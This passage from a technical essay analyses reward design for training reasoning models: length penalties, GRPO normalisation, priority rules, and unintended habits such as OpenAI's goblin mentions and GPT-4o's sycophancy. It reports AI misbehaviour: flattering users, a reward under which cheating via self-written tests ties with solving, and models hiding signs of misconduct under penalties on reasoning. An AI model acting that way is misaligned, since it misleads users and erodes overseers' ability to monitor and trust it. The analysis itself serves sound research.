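If all the rollouts for a prompt are correct, the gate is open for all of them and has no effect. Their rewards then differ only because of length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges that difference as before. For example, if one of eight correct answers exceeds the length limit and gets no brevity bonus, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each, whether the bonus is 1 point or 0.001.

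Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report an experiment where this probably did harm. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which applies only to correct answers and depends on how many standard deviations an answer's length is from the group's average. On MATH500, the model scored 76.0 percent with a coefficient of just 0.01 and 60.5 percent with 0.2, compared with 87.2 percent for GRPO without a penalty. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, both versions scored about the same as plain GRPO.

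The damage was on the easier benchmark, as expected if it came from groups whose answers were all correct. Li and colleagues attribute it to the penalty's formula, which itself divides by the standard deviation of length. A confident model gives answers of nearly equal length to an easy problem, so an extra token or two counts as a large deviation. One trained model wrote a single line of working for a question about rotating a complex number and got the answer wrong.

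Removing that division would not be enough, because GRPO's own division remains. Li and colleagues therefore discard groups with all their answers right.

### Adapting the penalty to accuracy

A gate with a fixed bonus can also fail over a long run. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 1,200 steps with groups of 16. Leaving out a bonus for format, their general reward is

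c + αc(1 − ℓ/L) − β(1 − c)(1 − ℓ/L)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the length of the reasoning, L is the limit of 8,192 tokens, and α is 0.3. The original model scored 88.8 percent on MATH-500 and used 5,553 tokens per answer.

With β at 0, only correct answers have a length term. One such run ended at 84.4 percent and 2,255 tokens. Another, with a different random seed, collapsed to 59.6 percent and 591 tokens. Runs with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 all collapsed, to between 61.8 and 66.2 percent. Across all their experiments, Lee and colleagues report that all eight runs with a continuous length term for wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the six runs without it. They conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse.

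The printed formulas don't fit this conclusion. The β term subtracts most from a short wrong answer and nothing from one at the limit, so it favours longer wrong answers. Two published methods also collapsed, but neither penalises wrong answers for being long. One gives every wrong answer −1, and the other subtracts more from shorter wrong answers. The only printed reward that does penalise long wrong answers subtracts 0.3ℓ/L from every answer, and it ended at 68.0 percent. Either the code differs from the formulas, or the pressure to shorten correct answers caused most of the collapses, as it must have in the failed run with β at 0.

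Lee and colleagues also argue, mistakenly, that advantages become infinite when two wrong answers have almost the same length. In a group of two, with rewards r₁ and r₂, each reward lies |r₁ − r₂|/2 from the mean, which is also the standard deviation. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, however small the difference between the rewards. They derive the value 1 in their own proposition before claiming that it diverges. Their proof lets the standard deviation shrink while holding the difference in length fixed, which is impossible with two answers.

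Larger groups also have a limit, about 3.9 for a group of 16. The problem is still that the push doesn't shrink as the differences do.

Their proposed method, ACOER, gives wrong answers no length term and adjusts the bonus for correct ones during training:

reward for a correct answer = 1 + α × log(1 + 5(1 − ℓ/B)) / log 6

The budget B is 85 percent of a running average of correct answers' lengths, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight α starts at 0.02. It grows by 2 percent per update while accuracy holds up, and shrinks by 5 percent if accuracy has fallen by two points or more over 100 steps. (The logarithm has no value for answers more than about 2 percent longer than the running average, so the code must handle those in some way that the formula omits.)

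ACOER scored 88.4 percent on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, cutting token use by 62 percent with almost no overall loss of accuracy. But on the hardest of the benchmark's five levels, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent.

This was a single run, and one of the two runs with a fixed bonus also survived, so it is weak evidence that the adjustments prevent collapse. α also cancels in groups where every answer is right, so the control loop can relax the pressure on harder prompts but hardly at all on the easiest ones.

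### Multiplying instead of adding

A gate needs a clear line between success and failure. When a reward model gives scores on a continuous scale, the designer has to choose a threshold, and answers just above and below it get very different treatment. Li and colleagues multiply the primary reward R by a factor that falls with length:

reward = R / (1 + α × ℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ̄ is the average length in the group. If R is 0 or 1, this is the same as a gate, since a wrong answer scores 0 at any length. If R is continuous, length matters more as the quality of the answer rises. R must not be negative, because dividing a negative score by a larger number would reward extra length. They therefore convert the reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1.

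They call the method GR³ and choose α by a rule instead of by trial and error. A top-scoring answer of average length should not get a negative advantage, which requires

R_max / (1 + α) ≥ the group's mean reward after rescaling

Different values of α are tested early in training, and the largest one that meets this condition in nearly all groups, for example 99.9 percent, is chosen. For mathematics, that value was 0.33.

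A coefficient of 0.33 is not small. With a binary reward, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75, and a correct answer half as long earns 0.86. The shorter style therefore has the higher expected reward even if it is correct up to 12 percent less often in relative terms. The calibration avoids discouraging a typical good answer, but it doesn't guarantee that accuracy comes first.

The results were nevertheless good. The table gives accuracy and average tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

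| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4%; 13,213 | 57.1%; 11,079 | 60.1%; 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4%; 14,032 | 44.7%; 12,540 | 46.9%; 8,582 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8%; 6,385 | 90.3%; 7,256 | 93.0%; 3,090 |
| MATH500 | 92.1%; 3,994 | 92.1%; 5,006 | 94.0%; 1,764 |

GR³ beat plain GRPO on all four benchmarks with far fewer tokens. On the LiveCodeBench programming test, however, it scored 41.6 against GRPO's 42.4, using about 30 percent fewer tokens. On a smaller model, setting α to 1.0 shortened answers further but lost much of the gain in accuracy. Values below 0.33 lengthened answers without a consistent improvement.

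For chat, the coefficient was 0.00133. Plain GRPO doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer length on the Arena-Hard benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6. GR³ scored 92.8 with 1,178 tokens. Such a small coefficient probably had a large effect because converting the scores squeezes those of the best answers towards 1, leaving near-ties whose small differences GRPO's division then enlarges. In the same setting, Li and colleagues tried gates with several thresholds, but all of them did worse than plain GRPO and made answers too short.

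### Comparing correct answers with each other

In a mixed group, a shared average also weakens the reward for being right. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, work this out for a penalty of γ per token on correct answers. If a share p of the group is right and an answer has the average length L̄ of the correct ones, its advantage before division is

(1 − p)(1 − γL̄)

Without the penalty it would be 1 − p. Peng and colleagues call this dilution, because the zero scores of wrong answers lower the average that length is measured against. Dilution doesn't change which correct answers training prefers, and with a total penalty of 0.01 it removes only 1 percent of correct answers' lead over wrong ones. It matters when γL̄ is large, as it can be on hard problems that need long reasoning.

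Their method, DDCA, keeps the two comparisons apart. Each answer gets an accuracy advantage, which is its correctness minus the average for the other answers. A correct answer then loses

β × (n/N) × (s − average s of the other correct answers)

where n of the N answers are correct. The score s lies between 0 and 1, and rises with the number of standard deviations by which an answer exceeds the average correct length. The factor n/N weakens the penalty on hard problems. With two correct answers out of eight, it is a quarter of its full strength.

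DDCA doesn't divide the total by a standard deviation, so β keeps its effect even when every answer is right. But it measures length in standard deviations, so, like GDPO, it enlarges trivial differences in length.

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DDCA averaged 68.5 percent accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and used 4,908 tokens, compared with 68.1 percent and 6,061 tokens for training without a length penalty. With DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, DDCA cut tokens on grade-school problems by 60 percent with no loss of accuracy, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 31.1 to 29.8 percent.

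The difficulty factor seems to be the most important part. When Peng and colleagues removed it from the first model's training, accuracy on the easier MATH problems hardly changed, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5 to 21.9 percent, the same as before training. This matches the earlier example, in which no single coefficient suited both easy and hard prompts.

Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, also adjust for difficulty. In their method, DEPO, a correct answer's length reward is

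−α(1 − e^(−αδ)) × (ℓ − mean) / std

where δ is the number of correct answers in the group, and the mean and standard deviation cover only the correct ones. With α at 0.2 and groups of eight, the multiplier is 0.07 when two answers are right and 0.16 when all eight are. However, DEPO then applies GRPO's normal division, which cancels the multiplier in groups with all their answers right.

DEPO clips the advantages in those groups. It raises any negative advantage of a correct answer to the smallest positive advantage in the group, and lowers any positive advantage of a wrong answer to zero. For example, four correct answers with advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 end up with 1.34, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45. Training still favours the shortest answer but no longer discourages the others.

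DEPO also reduces the reinforcement for text that comes after the model first reaches the right answer. A separate language model finds that point, and a program counts phrases such as "double-check" in the text after it. The more it finds, the more DEPO shrinks the advantage for those tokens, down to about half. The useful reasoning before the answer keeps its full reward.

The table averages the accuracy and token counts over four benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model. (The averages printed in the paper are almost two points higher than its individual scores imply, so these are recalculated from the scores.)

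| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 7,783 |
| GRPO | 69.6% | 7,441 |
| DEPO | 69.2% | 4,801 |
| DEPO without the length reward | 68.5% | 5,319 |
| DEPO without the reduction for text after the answer | 67.1% | 5,093 |

DEPO achieved most of the saving even without its length reward. On average, DEPO scored slightly lower than GRPO, but the gap was larger on the two AIME sets, at 2.3 and 2.8 points. It scored higher on the two easier sets.

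### Teachers in order of priority

Jang and colleagues train specialist models, each for a particular aim, and then use them as teachers for a single student model, which avoids adding the rewards together. The student writes an answer, a teacher provides its own probabilities for each next token, and the student learns to match them.

A fixed order of aims decides which teacher corrects each answer. With correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness in that order, the rule works as follows:

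1. If the answer is wrong, the teacher for correctness corrects it.
2. If it is right but its reasoning scores below the group's average, the teacher for reasoning corrects it. (In this setting, one model teaches both aims.)
3. If it passes both checks but is less concise than average, the teacher for conciseness corrects it.
4. If it passes every check, the student imitates itself, so it learns nothing new from that answer.

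This applies a lexicographic order to each answer, but it doesn't guarantee a lexicographically optimal policy. A correction that makes one answer shorter can still make the student less accurate elsewhere. Jang and colleagues therefore add a projection. They treat each teacher's correction as a list of changes to the log probabilities of all possible next tokens. If a lower-priority correction d points against a higher-priority one h, meaning that their inner product d·h is negative, they replace it with

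d − (d·h / ‖h‖²) × h

which removes the opposing part and leaves the rest.

With two teachers, the student's accuracy rose from 71.1 to 74.5 percent, about the same as that of the teacher for correctness. The student also achieved 46.9 percent of the conciseness specialist's gain in conciseness. But the teacher for correctness and reasoning already had 39.2 percent of the specialist's gain, so the conciseness teacher may have added little. The student's accuracy was about one point above the gated run's, within the margin of error.

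The student kept 95 percent of the gain in accuracy with the ordered rule and no projection, but only 30 percent when the teachers corrected answers at random. The projection was almost inactive with two teachers. With four, it raised the share of the accuracy gain that the student kept from 54 to 91 percent, but lowered the share of the conciseness gain from 40 to 28 percent.

A long list of priorities can leave the last ones with few examples. Jang and colleagues' larger setting has five aims, with correctness first, three measures of reasoning next and conciseness last. If 71 percent of answers are correct and each reasoning check rejects half of the answers that reach it, only 9 percent reach the conciseness check. In the experiment, the student ended slightly below its starting level on two of the middle aims, verification and efficiency.

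### A priority rule that works backwards

A reward can have "lexicographic" in its description and still favour the wrong aims. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas, which a judge marks against nine criteria. Five are primary, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, such as length and layout. The printed reward has two cases:

- If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets.
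- Otherwise, the reward is the number of all criteria it meets.

A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones scores 7. If the model improves it to meet a fourth primary criterion, the score falls to 4, and a proposal that meets all nine criteria scores only 5. The best policy under this formula is to meet exactly three of the five primary criteria and all four secondary ones.

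The formula's stated purpose is to stop secondary criteria from diluting the signal once a proposal is nearly good enough. But it removes their points without replacing them, so a proposal loses points when it crosses the threshold.

The flaw could have had little effect on the trained model's first drafts, which met about 1.5 primary criteria on average according to a separate judge, well below the threshold. After one round of feedback the average was 3.2, close to the point where the reward drops. The untrained model's revised proposals averaged 2.7, so the flaw did not prevent improvement. The code may also differ from the printed formula.

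A weighted sum would have given the intended order. If each primary criterion is worth 5 points and each secondary one is worth 1, all four secondary criteria are worth less than a single primary one. A proposal that meets three primary and four secondary criteria scores 19, one that meets only four primary criteria scores 20, and a perfect proposal scores 29.

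## When a small reward shifts more than intended

Gates and priority orders keep a secondary aim secondary only if the designer knows what raises the secondary reward. A score for a broad quality such as playfulness may also favour one particular word, which then breaks ties between answers that are otherwise equally good.

### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the best-documented case. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases didn't look alarming at the time, since a single mention of a goblin in an answer is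 harmless.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 and clearly concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users can choose. This personality, "Nerdy", had standing instructions to be a playful, wise and enthusiastic mentor. It produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions to use playful language explain part of this. But the habit was growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited.

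Comparing answers to the same task matters because tasks differ in both their usual reward and their usual number of goblins. Suppose requests for fantasy stories earn 0.8 on average and 30 percent of the answers mention goblins, while tax questions earn 0.5 and 1 percent do. With equal numbers of each, the goblin answers average 0.79 and the others 0.62, even if the reward ignores the word completely. Within each task the difference is zero. The same-task difference is also the one that drives training in an algorithm such as GRPO. (OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used.)

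The comparison still can't show that the word itself raised the score, because answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too. Scoring the same answer twice, once with the goblin edited out, would settle that. The difference was positive in 76.2 percent of datasets, but that figure doesn't measure how large the difference was.

The company had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same factor. For example, if their frequency rose from 1 to 10 percent with the instructions, it would have risen from about 0.01 to 0.1 percent without them. Because the model uses the same parameters in both cases, a habit learned in one can easily carry over to the other.

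There was a second route. Developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them, so a tic in the answers of one model can become part of the starting point of the next. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

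Goblin references spread unevenly across the personalities that people used. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's chart of the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. References rose by 3,881 percent for Nerdy, 737 percent for Quirky and 453 percent for Cynical, but hardly changed or fell slightly for Professional and Efficient, perhaps because efficient answers have little room for metaphors.

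OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

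The theory of ties suggests why removing the reward would not have been enough. Without the reward, equally good answers score the same whether or not they mention a goblin, so nothing pushes the model back towards its old habits. Undoing the change takes something that favours answers without goblins, such as filtered examples or an opposite reward.

### A controlled version of the same fault

Reward models, which learn to score answers from people's preferences, rarely give two answers exactly the same score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a fault and mentions the goblins as an example of what it can cause. One of its test prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, scored slightly higher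 than Farah, at −18.8.

They then created the fault deliberately by training reward models on pairs of responses. In 80 or 90 percent of the pairs, one response followed the user's instructions and the other didn't, with no difference in tone. In the remaining pairs, both responses were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly", so hedging served only as a tie-breaker in the data.

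The effect was larger in training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained against these reward models with GRPO, three times per setting. Correctness rose at first and then declined. With 20 percent of hedging pairs, the model hedged excessively and followed instructions less well. With 10 percent, correctness still suffered, though the hedging was less conspicuous. In one example, the model answered a riddle with "most likely a Casino" at step 32, and by step 112 it was adding "possibly" to almost every clause.

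The reward model combines everything it has learned into a single score, and nothing ensures that hedging contributes less to that score than correctness does. Viswanathan and colleagues address this by treating answers with near-equal scores as ties. They score each answer four times, each time with a random 2 percent of the reward model's units switched off, to estimate how uncertain the score is. They then cluster answers whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount, and use the rank of each answer's cluster as its reward. This reduced the hedging and preserved correctness. All the training runs used one base model, so it is unclear how well the method works with others.

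### The GPT-4o update

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company started the rollout on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

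OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names an added reward as one probable cause of a model update's sycophancy. The reward was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

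A threshold could produce this pattern. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, and two new rewards add 0.2 and 0.15 points to the flattering answer. The frank answer still wins if only one of the new rewards is added, but the flattering answer leads by 0.05 if both are. OpenAI tests many of its adjustments independently before combining them, and separate tests would miss a threshold that only the combination crosses. These numbers are invented, and some of the real changes were not rewards.

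The pre-launch review didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy specifically.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the size of the reward involved, and it may not have been small. The goblin report attributes model behaviour to "many small incentives", but it also says that the company unknowingly gave "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors.

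Neither account shows a policy jump in the mathematical sense, which would require comparing runs that differ only in the reward. Mentions of goblins increased over several generations of models that also differed in many other ways. GPT-4o changed abruptly for its users, but any release replaces one finished model with another within days, even if the model changed gradually during training.

### The experiments in *The Policy Cliff*

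Xu proved the theorem on such jumps and cites the GPT-4o update as an example of a sudden change in style. Xu also ran an experiment with a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which handles images as well as text. The experiment used three kinds of prompt (safety, human values and general requests), each with its own reward model.

- Model-1 was the baseline.
- Model-2 had the same data in the same proportions, but a slightly modified reward model for safety.
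- Model-3 had the same reward models as Model-1, but its training data lacked about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

Both altered models performed very differently from Model-1 on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training data. Xu calls the result for Model-2 strong evidence that a small change in the reward can shift the final policy.

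The design can't support that conclusion because Xu doesn't report repeating runs with different seeds. (A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data.) Xu also tried a second training framework and found comparable learning curves and final performance, which is somewhat reassuring, but without figures for the variation, nobody can compare it with the gaps between the models.

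Xu didn't measure the size of the change either. A light edit to a reward model could alter a few scores a lot, which counts as a large change in the theory, so a large shift in behaviour wouldn't be surprising. The experiment also doesn't show that the competing behaviours were tied before the edit.

The comparison with Model-3 is even harder to interpret. Removing prompts changes the data but not the reward function. It also changes which prompts are grouped together in later batches, so it can have much the same effect as a new seed.

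The training algorithm could also explain both results. Xu used group normalisation with eight rollouts per prompt, which enlarges small differences in score between equally good answers. A slightly different reward model could therefore push training in a noticeably different direction even if the optimal policy had barely changed.

### How much identical runs differ

Some small models' results vary considerably between training seeds. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can improve language models, reports results for Qwen3-4B-Base over three seeds. Most of the standard deviations are between one and three percentage points, but one reaches 5.6 points in mathematics and another 6.9 in programming. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, two single runs will differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in twenty. With a standard deviation of 5.6 points, they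 will differ by more than 15.5 points equally often.

Published error bars usually reflect only the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed and found that variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error from the test questions. It uses repeated runs of one recipe as the control for judging every other effect.

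Results may vary less between seeds in larger models. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation of the pass rate on programming problems over three seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and at most about 0.5 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The settings also ranked in the same order with every seed. Xu's model was larger still, so the differences may well be real, and a few repeats of Model-1 would have shown whether they were.

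Steady test scores don't guarantee steady behaviour, though. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The question about the reward had two wordings, each used in half the runs. Some of the models claimed human-like feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. This is an extreme case because a model that rates itself can amplify its own early quirks, but no designer had changed the reward between runs with the same wording.

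According to the practical guidance in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a single seed is enough for measurements with a known, narrow spread, such as training speed, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy or any claim that a method is stable across runs. A report of a policy jump is also a claim about stability, so it needs more than one seed.

### What would show a jump

An experimenter would first need two behaviours with equal primary reward. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) contains a programming task that comes close. The model earns 3 points if its program passes the real tests or if a test function it wrote itself runs without an error. Code that compiles earns another 0.5. Solving the problem and cheating therefore have the same maximum reward, but their expected rewards are equal only on problems the model reliably solves. On harder problems, cheating has the higher expected reward,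 so the experimenter has to measure whether the two behaviours tie rather than infer it from the reward formula.

The next step is to train with many values of the bonus, including zero and negative ones, and with several seeds for each. Training should run without dividing by the group's standard deviation, because that division makes tiny and large bonuses equally strong. For two tied answers that start out equally likely, the table gives the share of the answer that earns the bonus after different amounts of training, as predicted by the earlier calculation for plain policy gradient.

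| Bonus | 1,000 units | 10,000 units | 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 38% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 51% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.001 | 62% | 94% | 99.5% |

The share depends only on the bonus multiplied by the training time, so it changes more steeply around a bonus of zero in longer runs. To an observer, a jump in the optimal policy would look like this steepening. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus would eventually stop the steepening. Real runs also have sampling noise, which can push the result toward either policy when the bonus is zero.

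The theory also predicts that, for a near-tie, the switch should occur where the penalty equals the value gap. Measuring the gap first and then finding the switch at that value over several seeds would be much stronger evidence than any surprising difference between two finished models. GX-Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test in a small simulation, with the KL coefficient in place of the penalty.

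The final style may instead depend on chance or on the starting model. If chance decides, runs with the same bonus end in different styles, and changing the bonus only changes how many runs end in each. To test the effect of the starting model, some runs can start from a model that already prefers one style and others from a model that prefers the other. If both sets of runs converge on the same style, the reward determined it, but if each set keeps the style it started with, the starting model did.

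A plot of final behaviour against the bonus shows whether the best policy jumps as the reward changes, whereas fast learning appears as a steep curve over training steps within one run. The agents that collapsed under a tiny prediction reward, for instance, did so because group normalisation had enlarged it.

To measure spread to other contexts, an experimenter has to test prompts on which the reward never applied and report those results separately. The goblin experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* has this kind of design, testing a trained habit with no standing instructions and with several different ones, including a string of random characters and the Codex rule against creatures. The habit could spread widely in such a test without any jump, because shared parameters are enough to carry it from one setting to another.

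### Length penalties and readable reasoning

A length penalty can also have side effects that an accuracy score doesn't capture. Developers and users read a model's written reasoning to see how it reached an answer, and shorter reasoning might leave out what they need to know.

In early 2026, Luc Feron and a colleague published *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, for which they trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with a penalty on longer correct answers. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning cited the hint as a reason for its choice. Models whose answers the penalty had shortened more cited the hint more often.

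Arora and Zanette had reported that their length penalty made reasoning less faithful in this sense. The results differ mainly because the two studies measured faithfulness differently. Arora and Zanette counted words such as "professor", so reasoning counted as faithful even if it included a statement that the model was disregarding the professor's opinion. Feron and his colleague used a language model to judge whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. By that standard, even Arora and Zanette's own models became more faithful as the penalty grew.

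The penalty made short answers more common, and if those were already more faithful, that would explain part of the increase in faithfulness. Feron and his colleague have no confirmed explanation for the rest, which is about 59 percent of the increase under the strongest penalty.

Models trained with the penalty also took more shortcuts. Qwen3-4B was asked to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text that contained one. Before training, it checked the text word by word and was right 94 percent of the time. After training with the penalty, its accuracy fell to 84 percent, and in half of the failures it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors. With 100 attempts per model, the difference could just barely be due to chance. When told to think step by step, the trained model went back to checking word by word.

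Very tight length limits can leave reasoning with almost no content. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a reward based on L1. With a budget of 50 tokens for every problem, the model eventually hit the target almost exactly but did hardly any useful calculation. For one question about a race, it wrote that the speeds and the difference in times were known and that the result was 14 metres, which was wrong. The text was legible but uninformative. In a milder run, where the budgets shrank gradually, answers averaged about 180 tokens and the reasoning stayed mostly readable, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80 percent to 47 percent.

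More text isn't necessarily more informative, either. In *ReTrace*, Felder and Miller (2025) showed people a model's reasoning either as raw text or in one of two interactive diagrams. People understood the reasoning more accurately, and with less perceived effort, when they used the diagrams. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats length and repetition as making reasoning less legible, citing research on the mental load they place on readers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that allowing longer reasoning during training may reduce the gains in how well an observer can monitor a model, even when the model's performance improves.

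Reasoning can become unreadable even without pressure to be brief. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports nonsensical phrases and random words in the reasoning of several models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward covered only accuracy and format.

The two experiments on length penalties used language models as judges. A direct test would have people read the reasoning of one model trained with a penalty and one trained without, then find the errors or predict the answers. The evidence so far suggests that moderate penalties make reasoning shorter and no less candid, but sometimes less careful.

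Penalties on what the reasoning contains carry a different risk, because penalising visible signs of misconduct can remove the signs without removing the conduct.

### When the abrupt shift is the wanted one

Xu argues that abrupt shifts aren't bad in themselves, since a designer can use them to move a model to a better policy when the original reward leaves several tied. The paper's main example, L1, is not ideal because its penalty can exceed the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is a better example, at least in mathematics, where it acted as a tie-breaker.

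The argument is sound, and the odds rule for KL penalties shows why. In the earlier formatting example, a KL coefficient of 0.1 made the policy respond so gradually that a bonus large enough to change the formatting could also outweigh a loss of 44 percentage points in accuracy. With a coefficient of 0.001, the policy responds much more sharply, so a bonus a hundredth of that size changes the formatting while staying too small to make up for wrong answers.

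The same steep response applies to preferences that nobody chose. With the same coefficient of 0.001, a reward model that scores answers that mention goblins just 0.0047 points higher would raise them from one answer in a thousand to one in ten at the optimum. A designer who relies on steep responses therefore has to look for such preferences in every reward. OpenAI found one by comparing answers to the same task after several models had picked up the habit, but designers can run the same check on sampled answers before training starts.
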